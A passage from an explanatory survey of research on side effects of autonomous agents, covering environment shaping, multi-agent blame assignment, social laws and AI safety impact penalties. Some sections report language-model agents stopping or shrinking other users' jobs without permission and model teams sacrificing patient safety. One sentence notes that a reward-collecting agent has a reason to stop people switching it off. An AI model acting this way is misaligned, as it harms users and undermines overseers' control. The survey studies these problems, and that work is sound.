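where E′ is the environment after the modification. The utility is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the change, so both need the same units. The designer can spread the cost over many runs. A sheet that costs 1.8 isn't worth laying to save a penalty of 1 on a single delivery, but over 100 deliveries it costs only 0.018 each time.

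### From sample trajectories to a covered rug

The algorithm alternates between planning by the robot and changes by the designer:

1. The robot computes its best policy for E₀ and gives the designer some sample trajectories from start to goal.
2. If the list of modifications is too long to try, the designer shortens it by comparing them in pairs. When two would produce similar environments, the designer drops the more expensive one, and stops once the list is short enough.
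3. The designer reconstructs the robot's policy by noting which action it took in each state, and estimates the penalty. The program keeps a record of the environment with the lowest estimate so far.
4. If the penalty is within the tolerance, the search ends.
5. Otherwise, the designer calculates the utility of each remaining modification, assuming that the robot's policy will stay the same. If doing nothing scores highest, the search ends.
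6. The designer tries the best modification on the original environment, and the robot plans again. If the robot can't complete its task within the slack, it returns no trajectories and the designer undoes the change. Otherwise, it returns new ones. The designer crosses the modification off the list and goes back to step 3.

At the end, the designer adopts the environment with the lowest estimated penalty.

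Suppose that crossing the rug has a penalty of 5, that the rug covers nine squares, and that the slack and the tolerance are both zero. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiments, removing a rug costs 0.4 per square, while covering it or blocking access to it costs 0.2. The designer then gets these figures:

| Modification | Cost | Predicted penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
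| Block access to the rug | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Lay a sheet over the rug | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Remove the rug | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

If the designer tries the barrier first, the robot's best remaining route takes three pushes instead of two. The robot has no slack, so it returns no trajectories, and the designer removes the barrier and tries the sheet. The robot goes straight across as before, the penalty is now zero, and the search ends.

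The program always starts again from the original environment, so it never combines two modifications unless the list already contains the combination. It can also leave the designer worse off, because it keeps the environment with the lowest penalty rather than the one with the highest utility. Suppose making a change lowers the designer's utility by 2, and the designer expects it to remove a penalty of 5, but the robot's new route still has a penalty of 4. If nothing else on the list does better, the program will keep the change, even though it reduces the penalty by only 1 and leaves the designer with a net loss of 1.

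### What the algorithm guarantees

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that the result is always admissible, meaning that the robot can complete its task within the slack and the penalty is no higher than at the start. They can't guarantee that it is proper, meaning that the penalty also falls within the designer's tolerance. There may be no permitted change that reduces the penalty enough, or the reduction may not justify making the change.

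The proof assumes that the designer knows the robot's exact policy and considers every modification. A designer who has only a few sample trajectories may miss a side effect that occurs when the robot slips, and so underestimate the penalty.

A modification is policy-preserving if it leaves the robot's policy unchanged. This is guaranteed if the modification alters only features that the policy doesn't depend on and the robot always breaks ties the same way. The robot then needs no slack. For example, if the robot's states don't include the rug, covering the rug, removing it and moving it out of the way are all policy-preserving.

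Some of these changes are likely to give longer-lasting protection than others. Shaping is robust if the penalty stays within the tolerance for every policy the slack allows. The sheet is robust because it keeps the box from touching the rug whatever route the robot takes. Moving the rug to a corner may not be robust, because another acceptable route could pass through that corner. If a software update makes the robot keep close to the walls, the rug will get dirty and the designer will have to modify the environment again.

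### Simulated rooms and roads

In the box-pushing experiments, the room again had 15 × 15 squares, and each action had a 10 per cent chance of making the robot slide to the right. Pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5. The designer could choose from 24 modifications, and the slack and the tolerance were zero. With at most five trajectories, the designer found a policy-preserving change that prevented the side effects. The change didn't affect the cost of the robot's task, and the approach worked about as well when the side effects had been unavoidable in the original room.

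The number of modifications that the designer had to try depended on how many trajectories they had seen. When side effects were avoidable, the figures were:

| Trajectories seen | Tried, from the full list | Tried, from a shortened list of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 or 100 | 6 | 3 |

The designer probably had more to try after seeing more trajectories because they included more slips. The chance of seeing no slip at a given point on the route is 81 per cent with two trajectories, but only 0.5 per cent with fifty.

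One of the baselines was a robot that learned from up to 500 approvals and rejections. When it avoided only the actions a person had rejected, it did about as badly as a robot that learned nothing, because the actions it chose instead could be just as harmful. Predicting which other actions the person would reject helped somewhat in the 2021 experiments, but not in the 2022 ones. However, the comparison favours shaping, because the robot had no slack and so ignored any feedback that would have required a detour, and because its states did not record where the rug was.

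The driving experiments used a map of 25 × 15 squares with potholes. As in the feedback experiments, slow moves cost twice as much as fast ones. The penalty for driving fast through a pothole was 2 if the pothole was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The designer was a road authority that could lower the speed limit, at a cost of 0.5 per pothole in the area, or fill potholes, at a cost of 2 each. In the version from Saisubramanian and colleagues, the car had a slack of 25 per cent. When the designer considered every modification, it prevented all side effects after seeing ten trajectories. When it considered only a shortlist of four, the penalty fell but did not reach zero.

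Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also tested between 10 and 300 cars at once. The cars had the same capabilities and model but different starting points and destinations. To evaluate a modification for several actors, the designer adds up the reductions in their penalties and subtracts the cost of the modification once. Shaping reduced the total penalty substantially as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did as well with few cars, but at 500 answers per car, 300 cars would require 150,000. Shaping for 300 cars took 752 seconds of computing with the full list of modifications and 491 seconds with half of it.

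They suggest that a lower speed limit may be best for a quiet road and filling the potholes for a busy one. With the costs in their experiment, though, the utility formula always ranks the speed limit higher, because either measure removes the whole penalty for every car and the speed limit costs a quarter as much. More traffic makes both measures more worthwhile but doesn't change their order. The formula leaves out the time drivers lose, so the designer would fill the potholes only if a lower limit pushed some car beyond its slack.

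### Earlier work on redesigning environments

The idea of changing an agent's environment is older than its use against side effects. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009) consider someone who can't control an agent but can make limited changes to its surroundings. For example, a website's owner might rearrange the page so that visitors contribute more, or a teacher might give out gold stars to make pupils check their answers.

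In their setting, the designer knows how the agent makes decisions but may not know its preferences. The designer guesses the preferences, changes the environment in a way that should work if the guess is right, and watches what the agent does. If the agent doesn't act as predicted, the designer rules out that guess. Suppose there are 20 possible sets of preferences, the result can be worth between 0 and 100 to the designer, and the designer wants a result within 1 of the best achievable. The method then needs at most 27 rounds, 20 to eliminate guesses and 7 for a binary search over the value.

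This assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate later changes. A pupil who noticed that careless work led to more generous rewards could mislead the teacher. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's robot is unlikely to do this, because it plans only for its task in the current environment.

In 2014 Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas applied the idea to planning. In goal recognition design, a designer changes an environment so that an observer can tell as early as possible which goal an agent is pursuing. They measured this by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, give the example of a robot in the middle of the bottom row of a grid, with possible goals in the two top corners. It can move up four times without revealing which corner it is heading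 for. If the designer blocks the first upward move, the robot has to turn left or right at once, and the measure drops from 4 to 0.

Their own method also works with other measures. One keeps an agent as far as possible from certain states on its way to the goal, for instance to keep people away from danger during an evacuation. A designer could use it to keep a robot away from a shelf of vases. As in shaping, every goal must remain reachable after the change.

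Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) redesigned environments where actions have uncertain outcomes to help the agent do its task better, and tested this on examples including a vacuum-cleaning robot. They called the problem equi-reward utility maximising design because the designer and the agent have the same objective. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's version, the two have separate objectives, since the robot's objective does not take the rug into account.

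Engineers already alter buildings and roads to suit machines. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare, turned air-conditioning units to blow sideways and improved the layout for its robots. They also cite proposals for traffic signs with barcodes that self-driving cars could read. These examples show that such changes can be practical, but they were meant to make the machines work better, not to protect anything from them.

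### Matching what the user expects

In more recent work, a program chooses the modification without anyone having to watch the robot. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse. The user expects it to use a watering can, not knowing that it can also use a hose. The robot uses the hose and splashes the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan published a later version of the paper in 2026 as *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*.

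Their measure is the set of facts on which the robot's final state differs from the one the user expected. The program has a model of what the user believes about the robot, but doesn't know which plan the user has in mind. It therefore computes the smallest and largest differences over all pairs of plans, one from each model. It then looks for the fewest changes to the initial state that bring the smallest difference to zero and the largest within a chosen limit:

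1. It allows one change at first, and more only if that isn't enough.
2. A planner chooses the changes, then a plan that the user might expect, then a plan for the robot that ends in exactly the same state.
3. The program computes the largest difference that is still possible after these changes. If it is within the limit, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the program rules out that set of changes and asks the planner for another.

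On problems from five standard planning domains, this took between about 4 seconds and 2 minutes. Going through the possible designs one by one was slower on every problem, by up to about five times.

The largest difference takes every possible plan into account, even unreasonable ones. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would probably be enough in practice, but the robot could still fetch it, so only removing the hose satisfies the test. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to more extensive changes than necessary.

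Sikes and colleagues' method suits surprises that the robot can predict and the user can't, so it also depends on the robot's model being right. In the first version of the rug example, both the robot and its user would predict a clean rug, so the program would find no difference and change nothing. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's designer can still protect the rug, because a person supplies the information about dirt.

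For software agents, the environment is often easy to change. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) recommends limiting an agent's file permissions and requiring its payments to be approved by a separate system that the agent can't access. Making irreplaceable files read-only would prevent Weld and Etzioni's softbot from deleting them, even if it had no constraint against doing so.

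A language model can also act as the designer. In *EnvHarness* (2026), one changes another agent's training tasks, for example by blocking actions or altering the starting situation. It has instructions to keep every task solvable and can't alter the test for success. These rules resemble those Saisubramanian and Zilberstein place on their designer, but *EnvHarness* is meant to improve training, so it provides no evidence about side effects. It does suggest a way to generate modifications automatically, which Saisubramanian and colleagues list as future work.

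### The work left to people

Shaping is useful only where someone is able and allowed to change the surroundings. A homeowner can cover a rug but can't fill potholes in the street. The designer also has to notice the side effect first, and waiting for that is too dangerous if the effect can injure someone. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict the method to effects that are not safety-critical.

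A person must also predict the robot's behaviour from a handful of trajectories. In the experiments, a program did this with full knowledge of the penalties, so the results don't show how well people would do. Prediction is harder if the agent doesn't always choose the best action. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) handles such agents in goal recognition design. A trained program predicts the worst-case distinctiveness from an environment and a model of how the agent behaves, and an optimisation method uses these predictions to redesign the environment. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made their goals easier to recognise. Nobody seems to have tried the same approach for side effects.

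A permanent change can also cause new problems. A barrier that keeps the robot off the rug may block its path during a later job or get in residents' way. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the robot repeats a single task, and their algorithm doesn't account for interference with later tasks or with agents that have different tasks.

Sikes and colleagues object that the method needs too much human intervention. The objection seems fair when the designer has to try half a dozen arrangements and wait for the robot to replan after each one. It is less persuasive when the only change is laying a sheet over a rug, which 74 per cent of respondents in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's household survey were willing to do.

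## Side effects caused by several agents together

When Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated 300 cars, they could add up the penalties, because a car that drives fast through a pothole does the same harm whether or not other cars are nearby. Some side effects can't be added up this way. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, each have to move a large shelf, and the shortest route for both leads through a narrow corridor. People can get past one shelf in the corridor, but not two.

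Neither robot does harm alone, so the blocked corridor is a joint side effect, one that depends on the combined actions of several agents. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes this case and a method for dealing with it.

### Why single-agent penalties miss the harm

If the owner tests each robot separately, nobody will object. When both are at work, people will object to A's trips through the corridor only if B is there too. A's description of its state doesn't include B, so a program that learns from this feedback can only predict the same average penalty for every trip. A will then use its slack to avoid the corridor even when the corridor is empty.

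A planner could instead treat the two robots as one large agent, but the problem grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 100 possible positions and five actions, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions. Ten robots have 10²⁰ joint positions and almost ten million joint actions.

Each robot's movements and task rewards depend only on its own state and actions, so ten robots can solve their tasks as ten small, separate problems. Only the penalty for side effects depends on what the robots do together. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed an open question about how to identify the agent at fault when people give feedback on joint actions.

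### Splitting the penalty by blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm, RECON, divides the joint penalty so that the robots can go on planning separately:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor, which already knows or has learned the penalties, works out the penalty for what the robots do together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, the program divides it among the robots according to blame.
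4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the primary objective and its share of the penalty as the second, within its slack.

To assign blame, the program asks how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had been different and everything else had stayed the same. It varies only features that affect the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. It also considers only states that the robots could really have reached. If R(s) is the penalty in the joint state s and R* is the largest possible penalty, the blame for robot i is

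bᵢ = ½ × [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / (sum of b over all robots)

The minimum is over the alternative states s′ for robot i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first line measures how much the robot could have improved the outcome, and the second scales the results so that the shares add up to the penalty.

Suppose a blocked corridor has a penalty of 10, the largest possible. If A had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been 0, so b is ½ × (10 + 10 − 0) = 10 for A. It is also 10 for B, so each robot's share of the penalty is 5.

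A third robot, C, now joins them. It is carrying a small shelf and isn't in anyone's way. Nothing C could have carried would have cleared the corridor, so its b is ½ × (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. The shares are then 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The formula penalises robots less if they are already doing their best, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend, but it never brings C's share down to zero. If there were 23 such bystanders, they would together receive 85 per cent of the penalty.

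### Other ways to divide a penalty

Researchers in multi-agent learning call this problem credit assignment and have older methods for it. A difference reward compares the team's result with the result if one agent had been absent. The Shapley value, from game theory, imagines the agents arriving one at a time and averages what each arrival adds over every possible order. For a corridor that any two large shelves block, the three methods give these shares:

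| Robots in the corridor | RECON | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with large shelves | 5 each | 10 each | 5 each |
| Two with large shelves, one with a small shelf | 4, 4 and 2 | 10, 10 and 0 | 5, 5 and 0 |
| Three with large shelves | 3.3 each | 0 each | 3.3 each |
| Three with large shelves, one with a small shelf | 2.5 each | 0 each | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 0 |

Difference rewards fail when there are three large shelves, because removing any one of them leaves the corridor blocked. RECON still assigns the whole penalty in that case, but it doesn't distinguish the robot with the small shelf from the others. The Shapley value gives the most sensible answer in every row, but calculating it exactly requires considering every possible group of robots, and 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups. RECON needs only one set of comparisons for each robot.

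A planner that puts the task first will use its slack to avoid even a small penalty, so C may take a pointless detour to avoid its share of 2. RECON can limit this by having only the robots with the most blame replan.

This also helps keep agents from overcorrecting. If A and B are both penalised for carrying large shelves through the corridor, both may go round, although one detour would be enough. If their detours share a second narrow corridor, they may block that one instead. Language models can make a similar mistake. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a simulation in which 50 GPT agents received a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. They crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

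The first round of penalties covers only what the robots did under their original policies, not the second corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a program to predict each robot's penalty from features such as the size of its shelf and whether it is in a narrow corridor. The training data can also include the alternative states from the blame calculation. The robots then avoid other narrow corridors without another round of monitoring and blame calculation.

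### Tests with up to 100 robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps for each. In one, underwater robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral if several of them came near it together. In another, robots in a kitchen had to keep food away from smelly bins. The third was the warehouse with narrow corridors.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects, with difference rewards, and with a "considerate" method that adds a robot's task reward to a measure of how others fare. They adapted the last two methods to these problems. With half of the robots replanning, RECON and its generalised versions had lower penalties than the alternatives in all three settings. In tests with 25 robots, most of the improvement came without changing every robot's policy. Some side effects remained even when every robot replanned,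 which the two researchers attribute to the priority on completing tasks optimally.

With 100 robots, basic RECON took 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen. The considerate method was faster, taking 1, 9 and 121 minutes.

They also ran two small wheeled robots on a map where some side effects were inevitable. The robots were in harmful states 40 per cent of the time when they ignored side effects, 39 per cent with difference rewards, 47 per cent with the considerate method and 10 per cent with generalised RECON.

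These results are encouraging, but they measure penalties and computing time, not how much longer the tasks took. The monitor also had the true penalty function, which someone would have to supply or teach it in a real warehouse.

That penalty function also fits poorly with the assumption that robots do little or no harm alone. For N robots with a harmful feature, the penalty is proportional to log(αN + 1), where α sets how sensitive it is to extra robots. Each extra robot adds less to the penalty than the one before, since an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. But whatever the value of α, one robot incurs more than half the penalty of two, so the experiments may partly reward robots for avoiding harm that they would cause alone.

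### Causes, responsibility and blame

RECON's "blame" is a way of dividing a number. Philosophers and logicians have tried to define what it means for someone to be responsible for an outcome, and their definitions can give quite different answers. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply one such account to plans that several agents carry out together. It has three parts:

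- A set of facts is a cause of an outcome if changing those facts, perhaps while holding some others at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set would do.
- A fact's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible number of facts changed and held fixed in such a case. If the fact is not part of any cause, its degree is 0.
- The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, when we are unsure what happened or how things work.

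When two large shelves block the corridor, changing either robot's behaviour would have prevented the blockage, so each robot is a complete cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. When three large shelves block it, two robots would have had to act differently, so each of the three has a degree of ½. A robot with a small shelf has a degree of 0 in both cases.

These degrees don't add up to 1, and they don't need to. If either of two people could have prevented an accident, the second person's failure to act doesn't halve the first person's responsibility. RECON's 5 and 5 are a reasonable way to split a penalty, but they don't mean that each robot was only half responsible.

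If a planner weighed penalties against task costs, the robots' behavior could depend on whether they split a penalty or are each charged all of it. Suppose a detour costs either robot 7, and one detour removes a penalty of 10. The detour is worth making, but a robot charged a share of 5 will not make it. If each robot is charged the full 10, both will make the detour, at a total cost of 14. RECON avoids the first problem by ordering the objectives, so a share of 5 is enough to justify any detour within the slack.

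Alechina and colleagues mainly study plans that fail. If a plan needs two tasks and neither gets done, doing just one would not have made the plan succeed, so each omission has a degree of responsibility of ½.

In the road works example, one contractor has to lay cables before another surfaces the road. If the surfacing contractor also has a preparatory task that must come before the cables, and does neither job, the cable contractor can't start and nobody knows whether they would have turned up. The cable contractor's responsibility is 0 if they would have. Otherwise it is 1/3, because one of the three omissions is theirs. With a 30 per cent chance that they would have stayed away, their degree of blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

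A program can calculate degrees of responsibility in polynomial time if each task has only one minimal set of earlier tasks that can supply what it needs. If tasks can have more than one such set, the problem is NP-complete. But the causal model comes from the plan, so it covers only the tasks and what they require. It includes a side effect such as a blocked corridor only if someone adds a rule for when the corridor is blocked.

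*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. By this definition, both robots are responsible when two shelves block the corridor, but no robot is responsible when there are three shelves. In the paper, responsibility is diffused when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome.

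A theorem about shared responsibility states that when two agents take turns and see each other's moves, they can avoid sharing responsibility for an outcome only if one of them decides it alone. With more agents, the group must in effect choose one of them to decide. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous choices, such as two robots entering a corridor at the same moment. Making one agent responsible also doesn't prevent side effects, since a robot with sole control over the corridor could still block it.

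Assigning blame is only part of holding an agent to account. Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that agents should also be able to ask each other for explanations, point out mitigating circumstances and use the answers to do better. RECON's monitor never asks a robot for an explanation, so it can't find out, for example, that A's delivery was urgent and B's could have waited.

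### Letting neighbouring robots coordinate

The simplest solution for the corridor is for B to wait until A has gone through. Penalizing each robot separately can't produce this behaviour, because neither robot's policy depends on where the other is. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, let neighbouring robots choose their actions together.

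The method starts from a graph showing which small groups of robots can cause side effects together. Each robot learns how good every action is for its own task and discards those that would exceed its slack. One member of each group keeps a table of the penalties for the group's joint actions. At every step, the robots exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the best total, a technique called distributed constraint optimisation.

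In one simulation, robots in adjoining areas make a loud noise if they push boxes over certain floors at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects, compared with about 50 per cent when the robots split each penalty equally and learned separately. With seven robots, coordination removed 90 per cent, but task performance fell by an average of 36 per cent. Equal splitting reduced performance by 46 per cent and removed fewer side effects.

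Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. Choudhury and colleagues tested at most seven robots, though they used an approximate method to limit communication. No one has compared the two approaches directly on the same maps. For a few robots that can see and communicate with each other, coordination seems the better choice because it lets them take turns. For a hundred robots, or robots that can't communicate, splitting the penalty is more practical. Choudhury and colleagues' method also requires someone to supply the graph, which means knowing in advance which robots can cause side effects together.

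### Rules made in advance

A warehouse could also have a rule that only one large shelf may be in the corridor at a time. Researchers call such a rule a social law. It restricts what agents may do, and is set before they start so that they don't have to negotiate later. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) showed how a planner can check whether a social law works.

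They express a law as a change to the STRIPS description, such as a new precondition or a forbidden action. They also let a modeller mark a precondition as one that the agent waits for. The corridor rule could look like this:

```
enter(robot)
  precondition:  at-entrance(robot)
  wait for:      corridor-free
  delete:        at-entrance(robot), corridor-free
  add:           in-corridor(robot)
```

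Leaving the corridor makes corridor-free true again. Without the "wait for" mark, a robot that found the corridor occupied would fail instead of waiting.

Waiting can cause deadlocks. If every car at a crossroads waits for the car on its right, four cars that arrive together will wait forever. In the warehouse, B would also wait forever if A's destination were inside the corridor, because A would stop there and never make corridor-free true again.

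Karpas and colleagues call a law rationally robust if all the agents reach their goals whatever valid plans they choose and in whatever order they act. A stricter version requires each agent to succeed even if all the others try to stop it. To check rational robustness, their program gives each agent its own copy of every fact and adds one shared copy. A planner then looks for plans that work in each agent's own copy but lead to a failure or a deadlock in the shared one. The law is rationally robust if no such plans exist, and any that do are a counterexample.

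This test can still miss the side effect. If both robots can reach their destinations while blocking the corridor, their goals are safe and the warehouse passes without any rule. The modeller has to include the people, for example as a third agent who needs room to walk and whose goal is to reach the other end. The planner can then find the case in which both robots enter first and the person can't get through.

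The robustness check still requires somebody to propose the rule. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, automated this step by searching through possible rules and testing them with the check. Tuisov and Karpas (2020), in *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents*, dropped the assumption that agents never revise their plans. With any of these methods, a rule can prevent the first blocked corridor, whereas RECON needs either a monitor that already knows the penalty or complaints from people. However, robots must obey the rule even when nobody wants to use the corridor.

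### Teams of language models

In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in language models by comparing one Claude model working alone with a team of nine copies, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers.

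One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the given data made it impossible to do both. The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

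The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and these behaviours explained them less well.

The missed sepsis cases arose much like the blocked corridor, because each programmer could complete its own part without checking what the parts did together. They aren't quite side effects in the sense used here, since safety was a stated goal. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a shared safety document.

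This resembles Naumov and Tao's conclusion that one agent should decide, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the two ideas of diffusion differ. Naumov and Tao ask whether several agents could each have prevented an outcome, while the experiments measure whether an agent that would prevent harm when alone fails to do so in a team.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and share a resource. In one simulation, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent serving everyone. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

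Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. The GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a measure of the group's success can hide harm to individual users.

The remedies that worked varied between tasks. When agents shared a food order or a travel booking, they often confirmed it before reading a message about what another user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, much as a robot waits for a precondition to hold. Opus 5 teams then honoured the other user's request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent when they tried again without the check. When only a team leader could confirm the order, the figure was just 47 per cent.

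In the computing simulation, by contrast, adding a leader helped teams of every size. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a leader may not be available when people's agents share a workspace that nobody designed for them.

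## How planning research and AI safety research on side effects compare

Most of the methods described so far come from planning research. AI safety researchers began studying side effects in 2016 and developed their own methods, mostly for reinforcement learning. The two groups use similar examples but make different assumptions about what the machine knows and how much harm it could do.

### Who borrowed from whom

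Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call for a formal version of Asimov's law seems to have had little direct influence on the later work. Amodei and colleagues describe it briefly near the end of their paper, in a list of earlier calls for research on safety, and note that it focuses mainly on classical planning. In their discussion of side effects, they instead credit Stuart Armstrong's informal 2012 work on "low impact agents". In a footnote, they cite McCarthy and Hayes on the frame problem and call it an obstacle to efficient specification, but they don't take the comparison further.

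The influence of AI safety research on planning research is easier to trace. Klassen and colleagues begin their planning paper with the broken vase example from Amodei and colleagues. Their position paper on learned models lists recent research on side effects, starting with a 2018 paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh about a robot that asks before changing anything. They add that nearly all this research, apart from two papers of their own, used Markov decision processes or something similar. Research on side effects thus returned to classical planning, where Weld and Etzioni had started, by way of AI safety.

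The reference lists of two surveys show how much of the older work researchers were overlooking. In their survey of negative side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues and the main penalty methods from safety research, but neither Weld and Etzioni nor McCarthy and Hayes. For the ramification and qualification problems, they cite a 2017 article by Thomas Dietterich. On the safety side, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) cites McCarthy and Hayes and the recent planning papers, but not Weld and Etzioni.

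### Three penalties from AI safety

An impact regularizer is a penalty for changing the world, which a designer subtracts from the reward for the task. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, most proposals have this form:

reward used = specified reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that some safe default, such as doing nothing, would have produced. The function d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and λ weights the penalty. The three best-known methods differ mainly in d.

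**Relative reachability**, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. If nobody can clean the rug, dirtying it puts every state with a clean rug out of reach. The penalty is much smaller if the robot can vacuum, because those states remain reachable.

**Attainable utility preservation**, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. It penalizes the agent for the average change, up or down, in how well it could do on each of them. The designer hopes that by preserving its ability to pursue many goals, the agent will also preserve what people care about.

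**The future-task method**, also from Krakovna and colleagues, rewards the agent for remaining able to complete other tasks later. In a deterministic world, the agent's credit for each task is the lower of the task's value from the current state and its value from the baseline state. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been anyway.

### What to compare the result with

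The obvious baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues found a problem with this baseline, using the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

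Turner and colleagues prevent this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. But sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise method penalises the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty.

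A classical planner that minimises change avoids both problems if only the robot changes the world. Its goal must still be true at the end, so it can't put the vase back. An open door counts as a change, so it closes the door if it can. Krakovna and colleagues similarly proposed that in reinforcement learning, the agent should keep receiving rewards in every state where the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent that keeps collecting rewards has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

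Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline. A car whose driving system suddenly does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different baseline that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. That would suit the car better if a competent driver is available.

### The assumptions side by side

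The table divides planning research into symbolic methods, which forbid or count changes, and work in which an agent learns from feedback and puts its task first.

| Question | Symbolic planning | Feedback, with the task first | AI safety penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know its effects? | Yes, from a model that is assumed to be correct | No, it learns about them after deployment | It must be able to predict or learn them |
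| What is change measured against? | Usually the initial state | Nothing, because a person judges the actions | The initial state, or the result of doing nothing |
| Who decides that an effect is bad? | Whoever lists the constraints or other agents' goals; otherwise every change counts | The person giving feedback | Nobody directly, though a designer may choose the extra rewards or tasks |
| What is guaranteed about the task? | Any plan found reaches the goal | The loss stays within the slack | No general limit, because the loss depends on λ |
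| Are unavoidable effects handled? | Prohibitions leave no plan; counting finds the least change | Yes, as far as the slack allows | Yes in principle, by weighing them against the task |
| How capable is the agent? | It searches a fixed model | It is an ordinary product that can't do catastrophic harm | Small simulated agents in tests, far more capable ones in the long run |

Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their 2022 paper on the box and the rug that the earlier approaches all target avoidable side effects, but their survey classifies relative reachability and the future-task method as approaches that do not depend on whether an effect is avoidable. The survey seems right, because an agent with a weighted penalty can still act when every option has some impact, although nothing limits how much of the task it may give up.

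### What planning researchers say against penalties

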